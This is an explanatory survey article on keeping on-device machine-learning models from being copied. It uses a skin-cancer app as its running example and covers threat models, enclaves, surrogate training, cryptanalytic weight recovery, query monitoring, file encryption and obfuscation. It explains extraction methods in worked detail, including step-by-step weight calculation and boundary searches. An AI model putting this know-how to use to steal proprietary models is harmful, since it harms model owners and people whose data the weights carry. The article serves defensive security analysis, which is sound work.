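# Protecting AI models that run on hardware the model owner does not control

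## What is being protected, and from whom?

On-device AI means running a trained machine-learning model on the hardware where people want its answers, such as a phone, a car, a camera, a laptop or a customer's own server, instead of in a data centre that belongs to the company that trained it. Engineers call such hardware an edge device, and they call running a finished model on new input inference. The model owner, who trained the model or holds the rights to it, does not want anyone to copy it. But inference happens on a machine that the model owner may never see again, and the device owner holds that machine and normally controls its operating system.

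Companies accept running models on hardware they don't control for practical reasons. *Build intelligent Android apps* (Chang, 2026), written for Google's outside developers, lists them: the user's data stay on the phone, the model works without a connection, short requests come back quickly, and nobody pays for cloud computing. It reports that Google's small language model, Gemini Nano, runs on over 140 million devices. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law in healthcare and finance often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers, which also favors running models on the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) includes drones, robots and glucose sensors among the uses that depend on speed.

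### What a copy is worth

A neural network has an architecture, which is the plan of its layers and their connections, and weights, which are learned numbers. Together they determine what the model computes. The model file that reaches a phone usually contains both. According to *SoK*, a survey of AI security on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it also contains the input and output formats and extras such as label lists. Anyone who has the whole file in readable form can run the model without anything further from its owner.

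The architecture is often the least secret part of a model. Google built Gemini Nano 4 on the architecture of Gemma 4, which it had already released openly. Many private models are even closer to a public one. A company downloads an openly available model, called the public backbone, and fine-tunes it, continuing its training on the company's own data until it does one job well. The company's own contribution is then roughly the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the backbone's weights, which anybody can download.

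Weights also carry traces of their training data. An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, or model inversion to reconstruct an approximation of the records. A stolen model can therefore harm people other than its owner. *AnBridge* (Farina, Della Corte and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates secrets that are "sensitive to the company" from those "sensitive to the user", such as a generic model that has adapted to one person's habits.

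A copy of the model is also useful for sabotage. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the weights and intermediate values. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers turned compiled phone models back into an editable form and then designed inputs to fool them. With white-box access, 89.03% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 10.23% using ordinary black-box methods. Oesch and colleagues warn that such inputs often work on other devices that run the same or a similar model, so one captured drone can endanger the rest of the fleet.

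Our running example is a skin-cancer app. A vision model on the user's phone examines a photograph of a mole, and the app suggests whether to see a dermatologist. Suppose the app's maker fine-tuned a public image model on private photographs from clinics. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the general form of this situation. Its attacker doesn't need the exact weights, only a surrogate model, which is an imitation that performs about as well. Model extraction means obtaining either the weights or a working imitation without permission.

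### Where the boundary runs

A trust boundary is the line around the components and people that a security argument relies on. In Microsoft's *Trust boundary* guidance, engineers draw it as a dotted line on a data-flow diagram wherever data pass between levels of trust. Attackers target these crossings more than anywhere else.

The trust boundary for a model on a phone can either include the phone's owner or exclude them. If the boundary surrounds the whole device, the owner is trusted, the attackers are thieves and remote hackers, and a screen lock is a sensible defence. But a screen lock doesn't protect the maker of the skin-cancer app from an owner who wants to take the model, because the owner knows the passcode.

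The other place is around an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor region whose memory the operating system cannot read or change. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are the usual examples. Android's protected virtual machines do a similar job using a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating system that controls which memory each part of the phone may access. Everything else on the device, usually including the operating system and the graphics processor (GPU), is untrusted. In a process called attestation, the hardware can also sign a statement about which software it is running, and a model owner's server can require that statement before it releases a model or a decryption key. Many designs put only part of a model inside the enclave because most enclaves have little memory and compute slowly compared with a GPU.

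An enclave can be designed to protect the device owner or to guard against them. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes AISeal, Google's enclave design for personal assistants, which is meant to protect the user's messages and calendar even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Running large models inside the enclave awaits a future integration. *Amulet* (2025) describes a research design for keeping models secret, with the user as the adversary.

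Unlocking a phone can turn its owner from someone whose secrets the enclave guards into someone the model may need protection from. According to Android's *Security* documentation, unlocking wipes the user's data and invalidates the private data of the phone's protected virtual machines. The phone's owner can then replace the software that keeps those machines isolated, so the isolation should no longer be trusted. A remote server can detect the change from the phone's attestation certificate, and a cautious model owner has good reason not to send that phone a model.

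From here on, the enclave's boundary separates outside adversaries from inside ones. A device owner is therefore an outside adversary, who must get information across that boundary despite having physical possession of the device. An inside adversary controls something inside that boundary, such as a signing key, the training process or a broken enclave.

### Five adversaries

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Huang and colleagues classify them by whether they target the input, the stored model or the running computation. For model copying, it is more useful to classify attacks by what the attacker can access, because each protection depends on some person being unable to reach some part of the machine. Oesch and colleagues define four profiles based on access.

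The lowest level of access is input and query access, the ability to choose the model's inputs and observe what the device reveals by design. An ordinary user of the skin-cancer app has this access. They can submit photographs, see the verdicts, perhaps with a confidence score, and save as many photograph-verdict pairs as they have patience for.

Software control means control of an application, the operating system or a driver outside the trust boundary. Phone owners can often gain this control, and so can good malware. If the app runs its model in the ordinary way, the attacker has white-box access even when the model is stored encrypted, because the app must decrypt it before use. An enclave limits what the attacker can see. In the design that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the enclave disguises the weights, sends them to the GPU for the heavy multiplication, and then corrects the result.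 The attacker can record the disguised weights and everything else that crosses the boundary, but not the true weights or the corrected products. The attacker also has the public backbone for comparison and a little labelled data obtained by querying the model, typically less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

With device capture, the adversary has the hardware and can read its storage, try its debugging ports, measure its power use or radio emissions, and attempt limited fault injection, which is disturbing the chip to cause an error that reveals information. Power use and emissions are side channels, which are information that a running device gives off unintentionally. Our app thief might now have an encrypted model file and a long recording of the phone's power use while the app analyzes moles.

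An attacker with laboratory access can also take a chip out of its packaging and place probes on its internal wiring. This may let the attacker measure keys and weights that no program on the phone could read.

The fifth kind of attacker is an insider. An employee with access to the training cluster can copy the skin-cancer model before anyone encrypts it, without needing access to a phone. Oesch and colleagues assume in their main capture scenario that the model owner and the release process are trustworthy, and they treat supply-chain compromise and stolen signing keys as separate scenarios.

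These profiles do not rank neatly from weakest to strongest. CLKSCREW broke TrustZone and Plundervolt broke SGX by using software to inject faults through the processor's own power-management controls, with no need for lab equipment. Conversely, a person can have a phone for years without gaining control of what runs in its enclave. A defence that stops physical tampering may therefore fail against malware, and vice versa.

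### Why a claim needs a budget

Oesch and colleagues ask that a security claim state the attacker's budget as well as who the attacker is: how many queries or side-channel measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. Changing any of these can change whether a defence holds. Every answered query gives the attacker another labelled example for training an imitation of the model. Side-channel attacks typically average many noisy recordings of the same computation, so a chip that resists an attack with a hundred recordings may fail against one with a million. If every phone carries the same model, the attacker needs to succeed on only one phone. Giving each phone a slightly different model might help, though probably less and less as the attacker collects more phones.

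Zhou and colleagues build the budget into their definition of security. The attacker gets *T* different views of the disguised weights and *B* labelled examples, and must produce a surrogate. The attacker wins if

accuracy(surrogate) ≥ accuracy(original) − δ,

where both accuracies come from the same test data and δ is the shortfall that still counts as theft. If the skin-cancer model is right 90% of the time and δ is two percentage points, a surrogate that is right 88% of the time is a successful theft. Time enters through *T*. The enclave in their model changes its secret disguise every few rounds, so an owner who leaves the recorder on overnight collects more views than one who stops after a minute. "The weights are secure" has no definite meaning until someone fills in *T*, *B* and δ.

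Product certificates tend to describe the attacker in words. Android's hypervisor, pKVM, is certified at Level 5 of SESIP, an evaluation scheme for connected devices. According to the standard quoted in SecurityWeek, a product at that level must resist expert attackers who have strong motives, plenty of money and possibly the knowledge and access of an insider. This is a demanding test of a hypervisor, but it doesn't measure how many photographs a user of the app would need to train an imitation of its model.

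### The assumption underneath

To analyze a photograph, a processor has to multiply the numbers that represent the photograph by the model's weights. Anyone who can watch every step of that arithmetic can write the weights down, so encrypting the model file protects them only until the model is used. Nearly all protections that try to keep weights secret from a device's owner therefore assume that the owner cannot access some of the computation.

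Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data that stay encrypted throughout, depends on the same assumption. The answer comes out encrypted, and the key that decrypts it would normally decrypt the weights too, so the decryption must happen somewhere the device owner cannot look. The method also requires a lot of computation for a small device, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues doubt that it is practical on many of them.

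Researchers usually state openly that they assume the enclave is secure. In *MirageNet* (2026), the enclave is "assumed to be perfectly secure" and everything outside it is fully visible to the attacker. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) treats the enclave as "a secure black box", free from physical and side-channel attacks. *Amulet* assumes a malicious user who controls the operating system, the GPU and the external memory, but not the enclave or its memory. Zhou et al. and Farina et al. leave side channels out of scope.

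*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) also assumes that the adversary takes over the untrusted side only after provisioning, the step in which the model reaches the device. The adversary cannot compromise the distributor or eavesdrop beforehand, so the threat model excludes insiders.

It is reasonable for researchers to assume that the enclave is secure when they test whether disguised weights leak through the GPU, because otherwise they could not interpret the result. But the result depends on that assumption, which is easy to overlook when the method is turned into a product. The "powerful" adversary in these papers controls the software and little else, so the analysis does not cover a device owner who buys an oscilloscope. Oesch and colleagues object to the assumption for this reason. They argue that, after CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, designers who make claims about captured devices should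 list which physical attacks they tested, which they mitigated and which they ruled out of scope.

### Where the research has gone

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025, apparently 61 technical studies and ten earlier surveys. Of the 61 studies, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences.

| Threat | Attack studies | Defence studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying the model (intellectual property) | 4 | 27 |
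| Exposing private data | 2 | 10 |
| Physical attacks, including side channels | 2 | 3 |
| Tampering with the model or its inputs | 2 | 3 |
| Inputs designed to fool the model | 6 | 0 |
| Exhausting the device's resources | 1 | 0 |

The defence column adds up to 43, one short of the total. Of the 44 defences, 27 (61%) address copying, compared with only about a quarter of the attack studies. The review gives the share of defences as half in its abstract and two thirds in its conclusion.

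The zeros in the table may partly reflect how the reviewers searched. They looked for defences using terms such as "trusted execution", "obfuscation", "model protection" and "privacy-preserving", which suit work on secrecy. A paper on making image classifiers harder to fool could use none of these terms, and might not mention phones. The table is therefore better evidence about research labelled on-device security than about everything that could protect a phone.

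Enclaves are the main tool in that field. Of the 44 defences, 15 split a model so that its sensitive part runs in protected hardware, and another 13 improve or extend the enclaves themselves. All 28 depend on keeping some computation hidden from the device owner. The attack studies do little to test that dependence. Both physical attacks in the review use timing, one on a phone's GPU and the other on a shared memory cache, and neither required opening a chip.

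## What can someone copy just by using the device?

Even if the maker of the skin-cancer app hides every weight perfectly, someone who collects a few thousand of its answers may learn enough to build a copy of the model. This requires only black-box access, which every user has.

An attacker who can only use the device can try to build a surrogate, which is a model that behaves like the original, or to recover the weights themselves (or numbers equivalent to them). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) distinguishes reproducing a model's behavior from recovering its parameters (its weights and other learned constants). An attacker can reproduce the behavior without recovering the parameters, because two networks with quite different weights can give the same answers. A surrogate is enough for a thief who wants to sell a rival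 app, but the true weights matter more to someone who wants to make the original model give wrong answers.

### Training an imitation

To build a surrogate, the attacker first collects inputs. For the skin-cancer app these could be mole photographs from the web, and the attacker doesn't need to know the correct diagnoses. They submit each photograph *xᵢ* and record the app's answer *yᵢ*. Then they train a model *g* of their own, adjusting its weights θ to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

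(1/n) Σ loss(g_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The attacker holds back some of the pairs of photographs and labels to test the surrogate. If it does badly on, say, dark skin, they submit more photographs of dark skin. The app supplies the labels, so the attacker doesn't need to get labelled photographs from clinics, as the app's maker did.

*SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) reports that building a surrogate took thousands of queries in earlier research. At ten seconds per photograph, a person could submit a thousand by hand in under three hours, and a script would be much faster. An attacker who starts from the same public backbone as the app's maker should need fewer queries, because the surrogate can already recognize shapes and textures.

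An attacker learns more from the answers if they include confidence scores. The model may label two moles "benign", one with 51% confidence and the other with 99%, and the attacker can use the difference to work out roughly where the model's dividing line runs. The maker could withhold the scores, but a patient would also want them when deciding whether to see a doctor.

The same method applies to a language model. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) based on everything before it, so a 300-token reply gives the attacker 300 training examples. Engineers openly use this method, called distillation, to train small models on the output of large ones. A model that only summarizes messages should be easier to imitate than a general assistant, because the attacker's prompts have to cover everything the surrogate is meant to do.

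### Calculating the weights of a linear model

For some models the attacker can skip the training and calculate the weights. A linear model with *d* inputs multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b.

If the attacker sets every input to zero, the output is *b*. If they set the first input to 1 and keep the rest at zero, the output is *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* gives *w*₁. Doing this for every input takes *d* + 1 queries in total. No attacker can use fewer, because there are *d* + 1 unknown numbers and each answer supplies one equation.

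A toy version of the app might score a mole by adding a bias to a weighted sum of its diameter and the irregularity of its border. If the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce scores of −3, −2.5 and −1, an attacker can work out that the bias is −3 and the weights are 0.5 and 2. If the app instead turns the score into a probability *p* with the usual S-shaped curve, the attacker can recover the score by computing ln(p/(1 − p)). Tramèr and colleagues used confidence values in 2016 to extract models of this kind from online services, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025).

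Now suppose the toy app returns only a label, "see a doctor" if the score is positive and "no concern" otherwise. The attacker has to find where the label flips. They keep the irregularity at zero and try different diameters, halving the uncertain interval each time. Twenty halvings locate the flip to about one part in a million, at a diameter of 6. With the diameter at zero, the same search finds a flip at an irregularity of 1.5. These two points fix the dividing line, 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ = 3. The attacker can now reproduce every label but still doesn't know the scores, because a model with weights of 5 and 20 and a bias of −30 has the same line.

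With *d* inputs, the attacker needs *d* such points, or roughly 20*d* queries instead of *d* + 1. For an image of 784 pixels, that is about 15,680 queries instead of 785. Returning only labels therefore makes the attacker send about twenty times as many queries in this simple case, but it does not stop them from copying the decisions.

### Finding the bends in a neural network

Many neural networks are piecewise linear. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs and passes on max(0, z), so it is switched off whenever *z* is negative. If the attacker moves the input along a straight line and plots the output, the graph consists of straight segments and bends where a neuron switches on or off.

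In 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used these bends to recover weights, borrowing ideas from attacks on ciphers. Their method compares the slope of the output at two points, and if the slopes differ, there is a bend somewhere between them. At the bend, the attacker steps a tiny distance in each input direction and measures how much the slope changes. For a neuron in the first layer, each change is proportional to the size of the neuron's weight on that input, so comparing the changes gives the weights up to a common scale. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

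The attacker still doesn't know which side of the bend the neuron is active on. The functions max(0, z) and max(0, −z) bend in the same place and by the same amount, since they differ only by *z*, which has no bend. Once the attacker has determined the correct sign, *z* or −*z*, for every neuron in a layer, they can calculate the next layer's inputs and repeat the process there, but a single wrong sign usually prevents them from recovering that next layer correctly.

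According to Liu and colleagues, the 2020 attack recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour. However, it found the signs by trying combinations, and there are 2ⁿ combinations for *n* neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with faster methods. In one method, the attacker shifts the input slightly in the direction that changes a neuron's value the most and observes how much the output changes. The team demonstrated sign recovery on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. But the experiment assumed that the attacker already had the unsigned weights, which in practice attackers could not get beyond about the third layer, so it made the threat to large networks look closer than it was.

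Liu and colleagues got further by collecting many more bends and filtering out those that belonged to deeper layers. They ran the whole attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. For one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they recovered 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output. That percentage mostly reflects the first layer, which is the easiest to recover and holds 24,576 of the network's roughly 25,100 weights. The network uses the few missing weights on about a quarter of the possible inputs. When the team doubled the width to 16 neurons per layer, the attack failed to get past the seventh layer.

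### Recovering weights from labels alone

If the model returns only labels, the attacker can't measure the slope of the output. They can still follow the boundary between two labels, such as "3" and "8", which also bends wherever a neuron switches. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses these bends in what it describes as the first complete label-only attack on trained deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of test inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't directly measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on handwritten digits.

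Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 from labels in 12.65 hours. LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network, a type that slides small grids of weights across an image. Much of the attack's gain came from a faster way to work out which bends belong together. In a test with 2,000 bends, it cut the time for this step from 847 hours to about a minute.

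Other researchers have worked on transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer stacks many similar blocks, each of which mixes information between tokens and then processes the result with a small network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered one synthetic block with about a million parameters. They needed less than half a query per parameter because each query returned 256 numbers.

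| Attack | What the attacker sees | Largest target recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw numbers | Shallow network, 100,000 parameters | 3 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw numbers | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons, most weights | 930 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Labels | Convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | 106 billion |
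| Zheng and colleagues | 256 numbers per query | One transformer block, 1 million parameters | Under 500,000 |

At a thousand queries a second, the attack by Ito and colleagues would take about two months on their smaller network and more than three years on their larger one.

### Would this work on a phone?

The attacks on ReLU networks generally assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any input, and that the model computes with very precise numbers. The first assumption is often true on a phone, where many private models share a public architecture, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) tries to do without it. The second is harder to satisfy through an ordinary app, because a pixel in a typical photograph has 256 brightness levels per color, which is too coarse for placing an input exactly on a bend. A phone owner who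 controls the phone's software may be able to bypass the camera and send the model any numbers.

Low numerical precision no longer seems a safe defence on its own. It used to look like a stronger barrier, since phone models usually compute with 16-bit or even coarser numbers to save memory. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers the existing attacks inapplicable to its own 16-bit convolutional models because of their precision and because they are larger and more complex. But Zheng and colleagues also ran their attack on 16-bit blocks, and their copies' outputs were off by less than 1%.

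Their attack has a different limitation, which is that it assumes the attacker can feed arbitrary vectors into one block and read the vector that comes out. A language model's user types words and gets words back, with dozens of blocks in between. An enclave that computed one block and returned the result to the GPU in readable form would come much closer to giving the attacker this access.

Realistic networks remain difficult to recover exactly, even when the attacker has privileged access to the target's internal values. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) assumes this access during weight recovery, which it combines with training on labels. Its reconstructions of two CIFAR-10 networks agreed with the originals 56% and 58% of the time. For now, the maker of the skin-cancer app should worry much more about surrogates than about exact recovery, but it would be unwise to rely on this lasting,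 because exact attacks have improved so much since 2020. Defences against these attacks may not last either. TraintoDefend alters how similar a network's weights are to one another, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) reports a way around it.

### Spotting an attacker by their queries

A model owner could also look for users who behave strangely. SODA, the system that Atrey and colleagues built, does this on the device itself. It includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it, and which does badly on inputs unlike those it trained on. After each query, SODA combines three measurements into a score:

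leakage = α × reconstruction error + β × distance between queries + γ × variety of outputs.

The team gave the three roughly equal weight. SODA flags a user whose score is more than 20% above or below the score for the training data after the same number of queries. Both directions matter because an attacker might send either inputs that vary widely or near-copies of the same one.

The researchers tested SODA on handwritten digits and on phone motion data, from which the model predicts whether someone is walking or sitting. They simulated 100 attackers, each starting from one genuine input. Some sent random inputs to discover all the answers the model could give. Others made tiny changes to the input to see how much they could alter it without changing the answer. The headline result is 89% accuracy in under 50 queries. Across three types of model, accuracy was 85–89% on the motion data and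 92–95% on the digits.

SODA wrongly flagged more honest users on the motion data than these figures suggest. The published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with a test of 100 attackers and 30 honest users in which SODA flagged nine or ten of the honest users. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 300,000 people in an app with a million honest users. Flagging everyone in the test would have given 77% accuracy. On the digit data, SODA flagged no honest users but missed between 14% and 22% of the attackers.

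A bigger problem for our purposes is that none of the simulated attackers trained a surrogate. SODA aims to protect the business rules inside a model, which it argues leak much sooner than a full copy. Someone who submits varied, ordinary mole photographs to train a surrogate might look normal on all three measurements. The paper leaves more intricate attacks, colluding users and generative models to future work.

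### Why limits are weaker on a device

The operator of an online service can count every query, slow down a customer who sends too many, and close the account. When the model runs on a phone, the counting has to happen on the phone itself, which the attacker holds.

If the phone is offline, the model owner's server receives nothing from it. If the app stores its count in a file, the phone's owner can save a copy before the attack and restore it afterwards to set the count back. SODA encrypts its records and regularly uploads them to the cloud so that an attacker can't start over by deleting them. For phones that stay offline, SODA suggests user authentication and monitoring the files. But it also assumes that the attacker can't inspect the memory of a running program. A phone owner who controls the operating system often can, and might also remove the check.

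An enclave could keep the count somewhere harder to rewind, but the attacker could then use more phones. Twenty-one phones that each stop after 49 queries produce 1,029 labelled photographs, and no single phone reaches 50. To link these queries, the model owner would need logs from all the phones, which raises the problem of who holds those logs. The owner could also require each phone to check in with a server before it answers, but the app would then stop working without a connection, and working offline was one of the reasons for putting the model on the phone.

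How much a query limit helps depends on how often honest users need the model. Few people need to check more than twenty moles a day, and with that limit an attacker with one phone would need fifty days to collect a thousand answers. A model that predicts the next word on a keyboard runs all day, so any limit that honest users could tolerate would be far too high to stop an attacker.

### The most that hiding weights can achieve

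Hiding a model's weights can't stop an attacker from training a surrogate, because training one doesn't require seeing the weights. Even if the whole skin-cancer model ran in a perfectly secure enclave, the phone's owner could still submit photographs, record the results and train a surrogate on both. The enclave would reduce the owner's access from white-box to black-box, and no protection for the weights could restrict it further while the app still returned results. Researchers who test partly hidden models therefore use black-box access as their baseline.

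The value of such a protection to the model owner therefore depends on how much more an attacker could do with the weights than with the answers. If a thousand answers are enough to train a good surrogate of the skin-cancer model, even a perfect enclave delays an attacker by little more than the time it takes to collect them.

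## How well are models protected in today's apps and operating systems?

In most apps, the model is a file on the phone that ordinary software loads into memory and runs. A phone owner who controls the operating system may be able to copy the skin-cancer model's file and get every weight, without submitting any photographs to imitate the model.

A copied model file is also more useful than a copied program, as Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025). Developers compile a program before shipping it, translating readable source code into machine instructions. A model file instead holds the model's architecture and weights, and a separate program called an inference engine does the arithmetic. A few engines dominate the market and most are open source, so their file formats are easy to recognize. A file from one company's app will usually work in any other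 app that uses the same engine, and a thief can convert it to another format and train it further.

Phone models usually store their weights in a compressed form, which can look like a disguise but isn't one. Quantization replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, and the file records a scale *s* and an offset *z* so that the engine can interpret it:

w ≈ s × (q − z).

If *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 10, a stored value of 60 stands for a weight of about 1. The attacker recovers the weight with a small rounding error, but the app runs with the same error.

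### Encrypting the file

The obvious way to protect a model is to encrypt its file. Without the key, the file looks like random bytes, so someone who downloads and unpacks the app learns very little about the model. Encryption also protects the model while it is being sent to the phone.

However, the app has to decrypt the model before using it, which puts a readable copy in the app's memory. Whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of any ordinary app, or alter the app so that it saves a copy. Keeping the key in the phone's secure hardware doesn't help much, because the decrypted model still goes to the app.

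An app could decrypt one layer at a time and erase each layer after use. This would defeat someone who takes a single snapshot of the memory, but not someone who records a whole run, because the app needs every layer to produce an answer. Adding a second round of encryption also fails, because the app has to remove both rounds to run the model.

### The first large measurement

How much of this happens in practice? Sun, Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, and found 1,468 that carried machine-learning models. To tell which models were encrypted, they measured the entropy of each file, which is how evenly its bytes are spread over the 256 possible values:

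H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*. Perfectly random bytes score 8. Ordinary model files in the biggest of the three stores mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the team counted a file as encrypted if it scored about 7.99 or more and wasn't simply compressed.

By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. Only 26% of the machine-learning apps from Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 59% and 66% in the two Chinese stores. The test counts only encryption as protection, so some of the 602 apps may have disguised their models without encrypting them.

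The team then tried to recover encrypted models from running apps. They chose 82 apps, favoring popular models in the Chinese stores, and allowed about two hours for each. Many of the apps required a local phone number or bank account to start, and the researchers got the machine-learning feature to run in only 29. They recovered models from 18 of these (62%, though the paper reports 66%). In 12 of the 15 cases described in detail, the app kept the decrypted model in memory until it freed the space, and did not erase it.

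The 11 apps on which the tool failed may still be insecure, because Sun and colleagues deliberately used a simple tool that couldn't handle apps that managed memory in unusual ways. The 62% figure also isn't a good estimate for all encrypted apps, given how the team picked the sample and how few apps they could run.

Some developers had added extra protection. The developers of one loan app encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted that too. Another app's developers also encrypted the code that ran the model. The maker of a malware detector left the model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model expected as input, hoping that nobody could use the model without the list. The researchers recovered what they needed in all three cases.

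Extracting one model can affect many apps because app makers often buy models instead of training them. A single encrypted model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph, appeared in 81 apps. The team counted 347 affected apps out of 866 that used encryption, including apps that contained the same models as the 18 they had broken. They didn't run most of the 347, but a model extracted from one app is exposed in every app that uses it.

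These figures are old, and app makers may have changed their habits since 2021. But the reason the extractions worked still applies to any app that decrypts its model in ordinary memory.

### Downloading the model later

A developer can have the app download the model from a server instead of including it in the app. The model owner can check who is requesting the model, refuse some devices, and replace the model without issuing a new version of the app. The app can also keep the model in memory without saving it to storage. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, so these presumably downloaded one.

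Restricting who can download a model doesn't protect it once it reaches the phone. Guyomard and colleagues point out that a person with privileged access to the phone can capture a downloaded model as the inference engine loads it, just as they could capture a decrypted one. The server can stop strangers from getting the file, but it has to send the model to customers with a genuine copy of the app for the app to work, and the phone's owner is one of them.

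A developer can also tie the model to the app, so that someone who copies only the model file gets a network that predicts badly. MMGuard, a system Huang and colleagues describe in their survey of phone AI, does this by making the model require a key derived from the app's digital signature. The app also checks at startup that nobody has altered the model. MMGuard slowed startup by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average, and its automatic protection worked on 37 of 43 apps.

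With MMGuard, the app on the phone generates the key, performs the check and restores the correct weights. The phone's owner can watch these steps or modify the app to skip the check. MMGuard therefore makes casual copying harder but does not protect the model from a determined phone owner.

### Disguising the model

Another approach, called obfuscation, is to ship a model that is hard to understand even in readable form. Developers can rename its layers, add layers that do nothing, hide the weights in unexpected places, or turn the whole model into program code.

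One kind of obfuscation changes weights in pairs so that the changes cancel out. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 2, sets negative results to zero, and passes the rest to a neuron that multiplies by 3. The developer could ship the weights 10 and 0.6 instead. The first weight is five times larger and the second is five times smaller, so the output is the same for every input.

A thief who wants a working copy of the model can use the weights 10 and 0.6 without knowing that the originals were 2 and 3, though the changed weights may puzzle someone who wants to study the model. Huang and colleagues call the general limitation "executable equivalence". However a developer disguises the model, it must still compute the original function, and running it exposes information that can help an attacker undo the disguise.

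The survey gives these figures for three obfuscation systems:

| System | Disguise | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Renamed parts, hidden weights, extra layers and connections | Similarity to the original structure falls to 0.67 | About 1% slower, 20% more memory, 3.2–59.8 MB added to the app |
| DynaMO | Paired changes to weights and operations | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
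| CustomDLCoder | Model turned into C or C++ code | No separate model file to find | Developer must ship generated code |

Researchers built DynaMO after finding that an attacker could get around ModelObfuscator by observing the model as it ran. In one test, DynaMO roughly halved the success of weight extraction but still left about half of the weights exposed to the attack.

Attackers can also leave a model's protection in place and reuse the app's own code to run it. *DEMISTIFY* (Ren and Zuo, 2024) describes a tool that finds a model inside an app, identifies the code that prepares its inputs and runs it, and generates a script that uses both. The tool succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular machine-learning apps on Google Play, or 82.73%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 62% from 2021, because the sample wasn't limited to apps with encrypted models. It shows that a thief can often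 use a model without understanding its format.

### Compiling the model to machine code

A deep-learning compiler goes further than disguising the model file. It turns the network into an executable, a program in machine code, leaving no separate model file or general-purpose inference engine. The weights are stored as blocks of numbers in the program's data. This should make the model about as hard to read as any other compiled program.

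In practice, a neural network is easier to reconstruct than most programs. One run of an ordinary program may follow only a few of its many branches, but a typical image network performs the same operations in the same order for every picture, so a single run with any valid input passes through the whole model. The network is also built from a small set of standard operations, such as convolution, which slides a grid of weights across its input.

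*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses these regularities to turn executables back into editable models. It uses a decompiler to translate the machine code into something closer to source code, and GPT-4o, a large language model, to identify what the less obvious functions do. It then runs the program, traces which function's output becomes another's input to work out how the layers connect, and copies the weights from memory.

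Some settings don't appear in the code directly, but simple arithmetic pins them down. For a convolution, the input width *I*, output width *O*, grid width *K*, padding *P* (the border added around the image) and stride *S* (how far the grid moves at each step) satisfy

O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If the input is 224 pixels wide, the output is 112 and the grid is 7, a stride of 1 can't fit. With a stride of 2, the smallest padding that works is 3. NeuroDeX finds such combinations by trying small values in order.

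The team tested 96 executables made from 12 well-known networks. It recovered nearly identical models from all 88 that were not quantized, after correcting a few mistakes in identifying operations or their settings. The rebuilt models gave the same answers as the originals on up to 500 test inputs, apart from small rounding differences.

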